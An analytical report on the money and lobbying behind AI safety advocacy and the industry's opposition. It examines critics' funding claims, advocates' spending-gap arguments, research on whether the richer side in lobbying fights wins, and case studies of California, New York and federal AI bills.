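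The donors may soon change. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to sell shares to the public, and many of their staff have promised part of their stakes to charity. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026) projects that the sales will free well over $100 billion for philanthropy, while Semafor cites an estimate of $370 billion. Both numbers depend on share prices and cover giving to every cause. If even a small part goes to AI safety, the AI industry's own employees will become a larger source of funding than the Facebook founder critics now point to.

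### Does the money buy lobbying?

In the legal sense, very little of it does. Most recipients are charities, universities and individual researchers, and many have no lobbyist at all.

The word "lobby" fits better in the everyday sense of trying to influence the government. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Open Philanthropy employee lukeprog credited most concrete progress on the worst AI risks to dozens of people working "mostly behind-the-scenes for years". His examples included export controls on chips, the network of government AI safety institutes and a draft European code of practice. He was advising people who put too much faith in public argument, but a critic could quote his remarks as an admission of lobbying.

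Election spending supports the critics' case better than any of Weiss-Blatt's totals. Public First's super PACs spent $26.4 million on federal races, mostly with money from a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. Nothing on that scale existed when she wrote her first essay.

### One vocabulary, several plans

The critics also describe AI safety as a single ideology, or sometimes a cult. Campos and Schiff, one of whom runs an AI risk nonprofit, partly support this. They trace the field to a few overlapping groups: transhumanists, who welcome a future beyond human limits; "rationalists", who gather on the blog LessWrong and try to reason more carefully; and effective altruists. They report the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture", and accept that rationalist habits of thought are partly responsible. Terms that MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute made popular,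 such as "alignment", now appear in government documents.

According to the same chapter, these people disagree deeply about what to do. MIRI expected AI to improve very suddenly and thought making it safe was extremely hard. The people who gained influence from 2015, including Dario Amodei and Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky, expected slower change and thought the problem was easier to solve. One camp now wants to halt the development of advanced AI until someone finds a way to make it safe, while another wants to build language models good enough to do the safety research.

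AI safety advocates disagree about whether Anthropic and OpenAI help, whereas a lobby usually has a settled position on the largest company in its field. Some think these companies care more about the danger than Meta does, and others blame them for speeding up the AI race. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI is still disputed. Critics inside the movement say it helped OpenAI grow and so made everyone less safe. Defenders answer that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant bought some influence over safety.

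Many people outside these groups share the basic worry. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties. More than half put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of control, at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The exact shares are uncertain because researchers who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. But Open Philanthropy can't have bought the opinions of several hundred academics at ordinary machine learning conferences.

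### Are they coordinated?

To some extent, there is. The best evidence is a grant that Weiss-Blatt found. The Future of Life Institute gave the Center for Humane Technology $500,000, partly to promote "messaging cohesion" among groups that worry about existential risk.

The same donors also pay for some of the journalism about AI. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* described the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays the salaries of reporters placed at Bloomberg, TIME, NBC News, the Guardian and other outlets. Its funders include Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a much more partisan article, called the reporters stenographers. Paying a reporter's salary doesn't prove that the donor shaped the stories, but it creates a potential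 conflict of interest, as it would if an oil company paid a newspaper's climate correspondent.

However, Weiss-Blatt's map contains hundreds of separate organisations, and Adelstein told Fortune that the picture was "more fragmented and less sinister" than she and Sacks described. The organisations share language and donors, but that does not mean they take orders. Groups that want similar laws usually talk to each other, and technology companies do so formally through trade associations.

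So the critics have a reasonable case that doesn't depend on the $1 billion figure or a conspiracy. A few donors decide which safety groups exist. Few of those groups have members who pay dues, elect leaders or could object to a position. Campos and Schiff call the movement "elite-led" and contrast it with the campaigns on climate change and animal welfare, which presented their causes early on as social problems. Weiss-Blatt calls it "top down". The 2026 polling shows that many people now share the groups' fears, but sharing them doesn't give people a say in what the groups ask Congress for.

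Funding disclosure is more mixed than the critics suggest. Weiss-Blatt could calculate her first total because the big grantmakers publish their grants, while few companies publish their gifts to think tanks. The secrecy is mostly in 501(c)(4) groups such as Public First Action and in projects such as the Secure AI Project that have declined to name their backers.

### Two letters and a set of subpoenas

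Members of Congress took up parts of the complaint early on. On 14 December 2023, the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which was setting up the government's new AI Safety Institute. The agency planned to pay outside organisations for safety research, and news reports identified RAND as a likely recipient. The committee leaders complained that the agency had not opened the funding to competition, and that too much AI safety research cited only itself and had never faced outside review.

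The letter was about procedure and scientific quality, and it didn't accuse anyone of illegal lobbying. That made it harder to dismiss than Sacks's later posts. Campos and Schiff similarly criticize the field for often sharing its work on forums without formal peer review.

Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, made a more serious accusation in November 2024. He wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland about the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation that Open Philanthropy has funded. Cruz suggested that the centre was doing political work in the United States and should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. That law, which is separate from the LDA, covers people who try to influence American policy on behalf of foreign governments or organisations. The letter did not establish a violation, and its concern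 was foreign influence rather than the influence of rich Americans.

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, including Encode, the Future of Life Institute and The Midas Project, to find out whether Musk was funding or otherwise backing them. It sent the subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents, as part of Musk's lawsuit over its plan to restructure as a more conventional business.

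Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena that also covered his private messages about SB 53, California's AI safety law. He said Musk did not fund Encode. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, so it was natural to ask who was paying.

The question about Musk made sense for the Future of Life Institute, which had taken his money. It is much harder to see why answering it required Encode's messages about a state bill. Small nonprofits also have to pay lawyers to respond to such demands, whatever the documents show.

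### September 2026

The charge reached the White House after an Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned on 8 September 2026 with posts that drew 173 million views. The leaders of several labs then called for slower development. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that on 14 September President Trump called fears of AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested the alarm was a "psyop" tied to the election and to competition from open-source AI.

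The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*).

Critics found more targets over the next week. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, traced the money to people close to Anthropic. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, noted that ties to effective altruism were also drawing criticism to some of the organisations that might inspect AI companies under a new law. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) singled out METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It objected that METR's chief executive had once supported open borders and that METR worked with RAND. The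 second objection is at odds with the claim of billionaire funding, because RAND gets more than half its funding from the federal government.

Money had become a minor theme by the time the memo on effective altruism circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo reported that it was written by a political adviser to Trump who does not work for the White House. The memo accused the movement of putting "shrimp over families" and possible machine minds over Americans. It also listed abortion and veganism, without directly tying them to Amodei. The movement's demographics help such attacks, though neither bears on whether an AI system could escape its makers' control. In a 2024 survey that Forlini cites, 70% of effective altruists leaned left, about 69% were men and their average age was 32.

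Some Democrats joined in. One donor, who had invested in an AI company, told Axios that effective altruists' beliefs are "crazy" and dangerous.

For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 posts on X from dozens of accounts and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the "woke left". All nine spiked just after Coxon's resignation. The most active accounts included Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz, the White House and Sacks's podcast. Johnston concluded that "the accusation fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets."

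Johnston is not neutral, since he runs The Midas Project and received one of OpenAI's subpoenas. His data show that people with money at stake spread the attacks, but not that anyone coordinated them. Opponents of regulation would have posted more that week anyway, because AI risk was suddenly the biggest story in the country, and some of the loudest accounts had no known industry ties. The same method would make safety advocates look coordinated too. Johnston concedes that many well-funded groups are promoting warnings about AI and deserve the same scepticism as any other powerful interest.

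## How do safety advocates use the spending gap?

Safety advocates also ask legislators to judge a message by who pays for it. They argue that technology companies spend far more on lobbying than anyone who wants strict AI rules, so Congress mostly hears the companies' views. They conclude that legislators should discount those views and listen more to underfunded groups that speak for the public.

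The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) made a mild version of this argument in its article on the AI lobbying surge, agreeing that industry "should absolutely have a seat at the table" and asking only that the voices there be more balanced than the spending. Others are blunter. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, an alliance of more than 50 organisations, uses the slogan "Big AI has lobbyists. Humanity has a Coalition." Senator Josh Hawley told Quartz at the end of 2025 that the companies "flood the zone", as they had over social media.

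Technology companies very probably spend more on AI lobbying than safety advocates do. That is a good reason for legislators to hear from other groups as well, but not to ignore the companies. A small budget also doesn't make a group representative of the public.

### Whole budgets against one issue

In the best-known press account of the gap, a TIME article, Henshall (2024) reported that Amazon, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft each spent more than $10 million on lobbying in 2023, while the Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent $80,000. Henshall called this a "crude metric" because lobbying reports don't show how much of each total was spent on AI.

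An advocate who skips that warning can divide one number by the other and claim a gap of at least 500 to one. That ratio compares a full year of the companies' lobbying on every subject with about four months of the Fund's lobbying on one, because the Fund registered only in September 2023.

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told TIME that Big Tech outspent civil society by "five to one, ten to one", although a larger ratio would have helped his case. His guess included academia, so it covers far more than the safety groups. It is still close to the 2024 and 2025 ratios between a quarter of Big Tech's lobbying spending and spending by the wide set of safety groups.

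CAIP's article has a similar problem with its total for Microsoft. Its figures for OpenAI, $380,000 in 2023 and $1.13 million in 2024, are more relevant because most of OpenAI's lobbying concerns AI. The 2023 figure probably counts outside firms' fees twice, and the 2024 figure must leave out part of the year, because OpenAI reported $1.76 million for all of 2024.

The article gave no figure for the safety side, although CAIP could have used its own. CAIP appears to have reported about $282,000 in lobbying for 2024, so OpenAI outspent it by roughly six to one. That gap is smaller than the one between CAIP and Microsoft, but CAIP's and OpenAI's figures both consist almost entirely of AI lobbying.

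To argue that states were too weak to control AI companies, CAIP's director, Jason Green-Lowe, compared Meta's $24 million of lobbying in 2024 with the $20 million budget of the Civil Division of California's Department of Justice. Meta's figure is right, but it covers federal lobbying on every subject, while the division's budget pays for a state's legal work. Meta's spending on lobbying or lawyers in California would have been a better test of his point.

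Journalists and watchdogs supply many of the numbers that advocates repeat. A Quartz story about the attempted ban on state AI laws cited $50 million of lobbying in the first nine months of 2025, but that total included Meta's lobbying on children's online safety. Tech Oversight Project's *$653 million in Campaign Contributions, Armies of Lobbyists* gave Big Tech's lobbying spending as $200,000 a day. By the same arithmetic, the narrow set of safety groups spent about $3,000 a day in 2025. A daily rate makes the contrast more vivid but doesn't show how much of the money concerned AI.

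Advocates can also count the organisations lobbying on AI, which doesn't require guessing how much of each one's lobbying spending goes to AI. According to Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI*, corporations and their trade groups made up 91 of the 100 organisations with the most AI lobbyists in 2025, including all of the top 30. Advocates can use this to show that Congress hears mostly from business, though it doesn't show that all those businesses want the same thing.

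### "All of the money"

On 21 October 2026, POGO published Brendan Steinhauser's remark that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", which he contrasted with public demand for rules. His remark covered campaign donations as well as lobbying, so it is fair to compare it with the election figures published that month.

A week earlier, Curi had reported that AI safety groups and donors had spent $48 million on the 2026 elections. Two days after Curi's report, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that the main industry network had spent only $28.4 million and had reported no new donations in the third quarter. Safety groups were still adding money. Tomorrow Together, a new super PAC, announced $4 million in spending, and Public First gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, a congressional candidate in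 San Francisco who has long worked on AI safety.

These totals show that Steinhauser's claim was wrong when he made it. They don't prove that the safety side was ahead, because the $48 million seems to mix money raised with money spent and the $28.4 million leaves out Meta's super PACs. He could have accurately said that most of the lobbying money comes from companies, which would have supported his argument nearly as well.

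The Pro-Human AI Coalition's slogan also leaves out the money and lobbyists on the coalition's own side. One co-founder, Anthony Aguirre, is from the Future of Life Institute, which has paid a law firm to lobby Congress. Another, Frank McCourt, is a wealthy businessman who used to own the Los Angeles Dodgers.

Industry groups also present themselves as the underdog. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* quotes Leading the Future's two leaders describing "a vast force" that wants to slow AI down. In the same article, a critic of the industry says it has "unlimited resources".

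Some safety groups can still fairly be called underfunded. The Center for AI Policy laid off most of its staff in 2025 and estimated that it would need about $150,000 a month to restart. That is six times the roughly $25,000 a month it had been reporting for lobbying. An advocate who quotes only lobbying reports therefore makes even a group that is short of money look poorer than it is.

### Are the companies against all regulation?

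CAIP's article claimed that Big Tech was lobbying "to block all mandatory safeguards". That contradicted Microsoft's public position. Its president, Brad Smith, had called for a federal licensing system and a new agency to regulate powerful AI.

Companies may have said something different in private. Congressional staffers and advocates told Henshall that the companies tended to favour permissive or voluntary rules in closed meetings. One staffer said that tech companies resist every attempt to impose mandatory rules on them. But Divyansh Kaushik of the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies thought that most companies were trying to strengthen national security or the economy, while also considering their profits.

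Better evidence for CAIP's claim came in June 2025, when AppleInsider, citing the Financial Times, reported that the trade body Incompas was lobbying for the ten-year ban on state AI laws on behalf of members that included Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. None of the four companies would comment, and they may not agree with everything Incompas asks for. Supporting a ban on state rules also doesn't mean opposing every federal rule, although Congress had no federal rules ready to replace the state ones.

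By October 2026, the companies were much harder to treat as one side. POGO noted that some favoured more oversight, and Anthropic was funding Public First Action. Sledge describes both election networks as the AI industry's, which makes sense for measuring how much political money comes from people who build AI. But Campaign Legal Center's $180 million total includes Anthropic's gifts to the safety advocates' side, so an advocate who quotes it as money against regulation overstates the amount.

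Commenting on companies that ask for rules, Amba Kak told a reporter that public fear of AI had made it untenable for chief executives to oppose everything. Their next best move, she said, was "to place yourself in the driver's seat". Kak co-directs the AI Now Institute, a research group that posted the remarks, and has advised the Federal Trade Commission.

If Kak is right, legislators should be just as careful with a company that supports a bill as with one that opposes it. This argument doesn't depend on a spending ratio or on the companies agreeing with each other. But it is almost impossible to disprove, because any support for a rule can be called steering. A staffer can only test it against the text that a particular company wants.

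### When a staffer checks the number

Checking a claim about lobbying takes a few minutes. Hillier points out that the research group OpenSecrets almost certainly has a page on any company, lobbying firm or donor a reader wants to look up. A staffer who hears that Meta spent $26 million fighting AI safety laws can open one of Meta's lobbying reports and see that it lists encryption, digital taxes and trade agreements.

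The staffer can look up the advocate's donors just as quickly, or hear about them from an industry lobbyist. Without having to defend Meta's budget, the lobbyist can reply that a co-founder of Facebook pays for much of the AI safety field. The lobbyist could add that the next wave of money depends on the AI companies themselves. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) ties a possible $40 billion a year in new giving to two stock market listings. These replies don't answer the advocate's case for a bill, but they can take up the time meant for discussing it.

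An inexperienced group has more to lose from such an exchange than Microsoft does. CAIP started in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. Even after it hired professionals, it met most of the staffers responsible for AI for about 30 minutes once a quarter, so an advocate who lost a staffer's trust might wait three months for a chance to win it back. A staffer who learned that the lobbying figure was wrong might also doubt the advocate's claims about what a new model can do, which are much harder to check.

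Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, and plenty of exaggerated numbers probably go unchecked. But staffers have questions that matter more to them than the ratio. According to Green-Lowe, one of their most common was what some other group thought of CAIP's policy, because they wanted to know whether a bill could pass. An advocate can answer that by bringing constituents from the member's district or a list of supporters, but not by citing Meta's lobbying total.

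### Naming the funders first

Experienced advocates disagree about how much to reveal. Green-Lowe thought the press had taken "an unhealthy interest in our movement's funding sources", and he credited CAIP with turning reporters' attention to its proposals, mainly by getting to know journalists and giving them useful information.

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) disclosed only part of its funding. It said on its website that several of its donors had made their money in the dot-com boom or at hedge funds, but it withheld their names for privacy. It did name Jaan Tallinn, who sponsored the organisation that gave CAIP seed money, and it refused money from companies that design or build AI. But Tallinn was also an early investor in Anthropic. An opponent could use that to cast doubt on CAIP's promise about AI companies, so CAIP would have done better to mention the investment first.

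Donors have their own reasons to stay hidden. A government relations professional who knew Green-Lowe believed critics had tied safety groups to their funders so effectively that backing federal policy work had become risky for well-known donors. This person suggested small donations might help. Small donations would also give a group a better claim to speak for the public.

Secrecy hurts the credibility of groups that campaign for openness. Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue and accuses Leading the Future of hiding its real aims, but it doesn't name most of its own donors. Transformer wrote that the accusation therefore "loses a lot of its punch". Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who had given the network's super PACs $500,000 under his own name, replied that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". It is standard in Washington, as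 is corporate lobbying, but that doesn't make it consistent with a campaign for transparency.

### A claim, corrected

Suppose an advocate whose group gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving tells a Senate aide, "Big Tech spent $67 million last year to stop AI safety laws, and we have almost nothing." This claim contains mistakes that also appear in real ones.

| Words | Objection |
|---|---|
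| "Big Tech" | The total covers four companies and leaves out Apple. |
| "$67 million" | It covers lobbying on every subject, and the advocate gives no source. |
| "last year" | The aide may read it months later, when it means a different year. |
| "to stop AI safety laws" | The reports don't show which side a company took, and the companies want different things. |
| "we have almost nothing" | The safety groups' lobbying is small, but their donors are rich and their election spending is large. |

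The company figures come from Bloomberg, as cited in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. A more accurate version would be:

> In 2025 Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft reported spending $66.6 million on federal lobbying, according to Bloomberg. That total covers every subject, and nobody outside the companies knows how much of it concerned AI. Groups that work mainly on catastrophic AI risk reported an estimated $1.0 million to $1.3 million, so the companies would match all of our lobbying if about 2% of theirs concerned AI. The gap in election spending is much smaller. Most of my group's money comes from Coefficient Giving, whose main donor co-founded Facebook and was an early investor in Anthropic.

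This takes about half a minute to say. An advocate with time for only one sentence could say, "Four tech companies reported spending $67 million on federal lobbying on all subjects in 2025, while AI safety groups, including mine, which Coefficient Giving funds, spent about $1 million." An opponent can still bring up the donors, but the aide will already have heard about them from the advocate.

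## Does the side that spends more get its way?

In Washington, the richer side in a lobbying fight wins about as often as it loses, according to the largest study of the subject. Technology companies have had similarly mixed results on AI. They very probably outspent supporters of AI safety rules in each fight described below, and they stopped some bills but failed to stop others. Every bill that passed was weaker than when it was introduced.

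### Ninety-eight lobbying fights

In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) studied randomly chosen issues rather than the scandals and famous bills that stories about lobbying usually start from. They drew organisations from federal lobbying reports, with the busiest most likely to be selected, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last issue they had worked on. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to Medicaid fees for social workers in nursing homes. Between 1999 and 2002 they interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials. They grouped everyone who wanted the same outcome into a "side" and followed each issue for about four years.

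No measure of a group's resources had a correlation as high as 0.1 with whether the group got what it wanted, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. *Partners in Advocacy* (Mahoney and Baumgartner, 2015), which used the same data, reported that the side that gave more in campaign contributions won half the time. The side with more high-level government officials among its supporters won 78% of the time.

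Money predicted so little partly because rich sides attract rich opponents, and partly because richer and poorer groups were often on the same side. Phone companies, for example, paid for a whole campaign to abolish a 3% telephone tax and recruited dozens of citizens' groups to "put a human face on this", but the campaign failed.

The companies' financial advantage is much larger in AI safety lobbying than in the typical case. Only 19 of the 98 issues had a big imbalance. Existing policy survived in six of the seven where its defenders were much richer, and policy changed in five of the 12 where the side that wanted change was much richer. These samples are small, but they are a better guide to AI than the 50% figure.

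In a statistical model of all the issues, money also helped somewhat. Moving from a weak financial position relative to opponents (the 20th percentile) to a strong one (the 80th) raised a defender's chance of success over two years from 76% to 94%. It raised a challenger's chance from 17% to 32%, though that effect was gone after four years.

A small group may also have richer allies. ACT UP, an AIDS protest group with no lobbyists, opposed the drug industry's trade association over generic AIDS drugs for Africa. The gap in resources was far smaller once the researchers counted everyone on each side, and ACT UP's side won when President Clinton issued an executive order. AI safety groups are often on the same side as unions and child-safety groups, so their own lobbying reports understate the opposition the companies face.

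### Why existing policy usually survives

Nothing had changed on 68 of the 98 issues after two years, or on 58 after four years. A bill has to get through committees, both houses of Congress and the president, while its opponents need to block it at only one of these stages. Opponents of change also almost always agreed on keeping things as they were, whereas on 22 issues the people who wanted change were split into rival sides.

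Defenders of existing policy had an 88% chance of keeping it for two years if the president's administration stayed out, but only a 29% chance if the administration wanted change.

These results don't prove that money is harmless. Earlier lobbying helped shape existing policy, so wealthy interests may already have much of what they want and spend mainly to keep it. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) uses a similar argument to explain an apparent conflict with political scientist Martin Gilens's finding that the positions of powerful interest groups affect which policies the government adopts. A few established groups can do well over the years even if total spending on the two sides of each fight cancels out.

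Companies that opposed new AI rules began with this advantage because Congress had not passed any. Lawmakers and lobbyists told ABC News in 2024 that the industry's campaign had worked, citing the lack of progress on AI bills. That is weak evidence, since most issues in the random sample made no progress either.

### Spending can follow a threat

A company has little reason to fight a bill that is unlikely to pass. It spends when it expects to lose something, so heavy lobbying is often a sign that a bill might pass.

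Google, for example, spent an average of about $261,000 a quarter on lobbying in California in the first half of 2024 and $10.7 million in the third quarter, according to LAist's *Why no one spent more than Google to lobby California officials* (2024). The legislature was deciding whether large platforms should pay news outlets for using their work. Steve Glazer, a state senator who was pursuing one of the bills, said Google had to spend more because the effort was gaining momentum. Google then agreed to a deal that included $55 million over five years for local newsrooms. Glazer estimated that his bill would have raised $500 million a year from the big platforms.

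Google's spending probably helped it here, but it is hard to tell how much, because the threat that prompted the spending also made an unfavorable outcome more likely.

*The Social Cost of Lobbying over Climate Policy* (Meng and Rode, 2019) compares the effects of lobbying by the likely winners and losers from one bill, Waxman–Markey, which would have limited greenhouse gas emissions. In 2009 and 2010, people could bet on whether Congress would pass it. Meng and Rode identified the likely winners and losers by checking which companies' share prices rose and which fell when the bill looked more likely to pass, as emLab's *Political lobbying and climate policy* explains.

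Lobbying cut the Waxman–Markey bill's chances of passing by an estimated 13 percentage points, from 55% to 42%. This is the best evidence here that lobbying changes outcomes, but it doesn't show that the bigger spender wins. Companies expected to gain from the bill outspent those expected to lose, according to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, yet the expected losers' lobbying was more effective. The estimate also depends on a game-theory model and covers only one bill.

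### Help for allies

Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them. If lobbying were mainly a way to buy or change votes, they would concentrate on undecided legislators instead. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) proposed an explanation.

In their theory, legislators care about many issues but have too little time and staff to work on them all. A lobbyist offers research, political intelligence and labour to a legislator who already shares the client's goal. The lobbyist doesn't have to change anyone's mind, because the help lets the legislator do more on that issue, much as a grant lets a charity do more of what it already wanted to do.

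The theory fits several facts that are hard to explain as vote-buying. One careful study of farm bills found that agricultural groups bought votes with extra contributions of only $180 in 1985 and $130 in 1990, which seems implausibly cheap. Legislators also make time for think tanks that can't offer campaign money. However, Hall and Deardorff reinterpreted earlier findings, so their article is more an argument than a test of the theory.

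The lobbyists for The Software Alliance and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund both described their AI work mainly as educating Congress, in the Fund's case without asking for support on particular bills. Both men had an interest in describing it that way, since "education" sounds better than "pressure".

Teaching lawmakers and their staff about a subject can also persuade them, especially when the subject is new. Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists sometimes try to change minds, and many members of Congress had no settled view of AI in 2023. A staffer who learns the subject from one side's slides may pick up that side's idea of what the problem is. Max Tegmark of MIT, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, compared being an academic amid the lobbying to explaining something in the front row of a heavy metal concert.

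If the theory is right, a small group can achieve a lot by finding one determined legislator and doing much of the legislator's work. In California, outside groups that help write and promote a bill are called its sponsors, and AI safety groups have repeatedly taken that role.

### California's SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for severe dangers, arrange independent audits and report safety incidents. It would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models, according to CSET. An analysis for the California Assembly lists the bill's sponsors as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice (now Encode) and Economic Security California Action. Both houses passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

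Accounts of this fight are most likely to cite Google's $10.7 million. Pleasanton Weekly wrote that Google spent $10 million that year to defeat AI regulations and a journalism bill. But Google's report shows that $9.75 million of its third-quarter spending went to two associations, which spent almost all their money that quarter on advertising firms and ran advertisements against the journalism bills. California's totals can include such advertising, which federal reports mostly leave out. After the payments to the associations, about $0.95 million remained for everything else, and Google listed more than 30 bills.

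Amazon spent about $918,000 on lobbying in the same quarter, and Meta spent about $366,000. Those amounts and the rest of Google's spending total $2.2 million in three months. OpenAI, which hired its first Sacramento lobbyist that spring, spent nearly $140,000 in the whole year.

LAist gave no total for the three sponsors. They almost certainly spent less than the $2.2 million that quarter, because that is more than all the AI safety groups in the narrow total spent on federal lobbying in all of 2025. The gap on this bill can't be measured because the reports don't divide spending by bill. Amazon's report for the last quarter of 2024, copied by the California Target Book, lists SB 1047 along with alcohol policy and several other AI bills. TechEquity, a nonprofit that favours AI regulation, still listed SB 1047 in a report for early 2025, months after the veto.

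Wiener did not think Google's lobbyists had made much difference. He said the company's work against his bill in the Capitol was "not a tidal wave of activity" and that it did more online and on social media. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, which backed the bill, told Pluribus News that investors had mobilised a network of AI companies against it. When a start-up founder criticises a bill online, the post costs nothing and does not appear in any lobbying report.

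The legislature, where most of the lobbyists were working, passed the bill anyway, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost without considering how risky their uses were. Companies had made similar arguments, so they may have influenced him, but he could have reached that view without them.

### The federal ban on state AI laws

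In 2025 the companies were the ones asking for change. Their trade body, Incompas, lobbied for the ten-year ban, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the Republicans' tax-and-spending bill.

Safety groups opposed the ban, but so did people with far more influence over Republican senators. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress against it in May, and 17 Republican governors did the same in June, because they did not want Washington to cancel their states' laws. Unions and child-safety groups also opposed the ban. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, proposed the amendment to remove it. Her state had passed a law to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices.

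The safety groups' lobbying budget for the year was about $1 million, too small to explain such a vote, and the companies' much larger budgets did not prevent it. The result fits the older research well because the richer side wanted to change existing policy and met broad opposition, including from many officials.

The fight continued in December, when Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws, much as Clinton had issued one on AIDS drugs after Congress dropped the idea. Baumgartner and colleagues found that lobbying carried on after the first two years on 87 of the 98 issues they studied.

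### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which relied mainly on disclosure and required large developers to publish their safety frameworks. Encode and Economic Security California Action were sponsors again, this time with the Secure AI Project. The Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 and the Assembly 45 to 7, according to the California Legislature (2025). Newsom signed it in September.

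An analysis for the California Assembly lists changes that lawmakers made to the bill on the way.

| Part of SB 53 | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Highest civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees only |
| Risk assessments of models used only inside a company | Public | Confidential summaries for a state office |
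| False or misleading statements | Banned | Allowed if reasonable and made in good faith |
| City and county rules on frontier models | Allowed | Banned |

The companies had plenty of money to lobby on SB 53. Google spent more than $3.5 million on lobbying in California in 2025, and Meta spent nearly $30 million to influence the state's politics, including $20 million that went to a political committee, according to Pasadena Now. Nobody can say how much of this spending concerned the bill.

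This time the AI companies were split. Anthropic supported the bill and spent more than $200,000 on lobbying in the state, compared with about $155,000 for OpenAI. Unions also supported the bill. Newsom had a reason to sign it too, because it included recommendations from an AI commission he had set up, as one of the bill's sponsors pointed out in a statement published by Encode.

New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after obtaining weaker reporting requirements and changes to the penalties. The super PAC Leading the Future launched in August, too late to affect the legislature's vote, but the prospect of its spending may have strengthened the companies' position while the governor was negotiating. Its campaign the next year against Alex Bores, the bill's author, could not undo the law, though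 it might discourage other legislators from writing similar bills.

Advocates can fairly call both laws victories over richer opponents, and companies can fairly say they got the parts they disliked most removed. A study that records only whether a bill passed would miss what the companies gained.

### The chatbot bills

Two other California bills from 2025 allow a better comparison of spending, because state filings cover both sides. Both bills concerned AI "companions", chatbots that people use for friendship or romance. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering these chatbots to children if the chatbots could foreseeably encourage self-harm or sexual exchanges. SB 243 was milder and mainly required warnings and safety procedures.

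Lima-Strong (2025), in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*, collected the filings for the first half of the year.

| Industry groups | Spending | Child-safety and watchdog groups | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber of Progress | nearly $200,000 | Common Sense Media | $94,000 |
| TechNet | nearly $200,000 | Tech Oversight California | $1,500 |
| Computer and Communications Industry Association | $60,000 | | |
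| American Innovators Network | $40,000 | | |
| **Total** | **nearly $500,000** | **Total** | **about $96,000** |

The industry groups spent about five times as much, although these totals cover other bills too and leave out the busiest months. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1064, said she had never before seen an opponent hire new lobbyists at the last minute to fight her.

Lawmakers weakened SB 243 by removing independent audits and exempting products such as video games. Several industry groups then came to accept it, while Common Sense Media and the state's paediatricians withdrew their support. In October Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064. The outcome was close to what the richer side wanted, although TechNet still had concerns about SB 243 and the American Innovators Network had asked Newsom to veto both bills.

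### Why some bills passed and others failed

| Measure | Who wanted change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | AI safety groups | Governor vetoed it |
| Federal ban on state AI laws | Technology companies | Senate removed it |
| SB 53 | AI safety groups and Anthropic | Became law after cuts |
| RAISE Act | AI safety groups | Became law after cuts |
| AB 1064 | Child-safety groups | Governor vetoed it |
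| SB 243 | Child-safety groups at first | Became law after cuts |

The companies very probably had more money than the safety side in all six cases, so which side had more can't explain why the results differed. Testing whether outspending the other side affects the result would require some cases in which the safety side spent more. These six cases do show that the companies' money doesn't always get them what they want, but they can't show how much worse the companies would have done without it.

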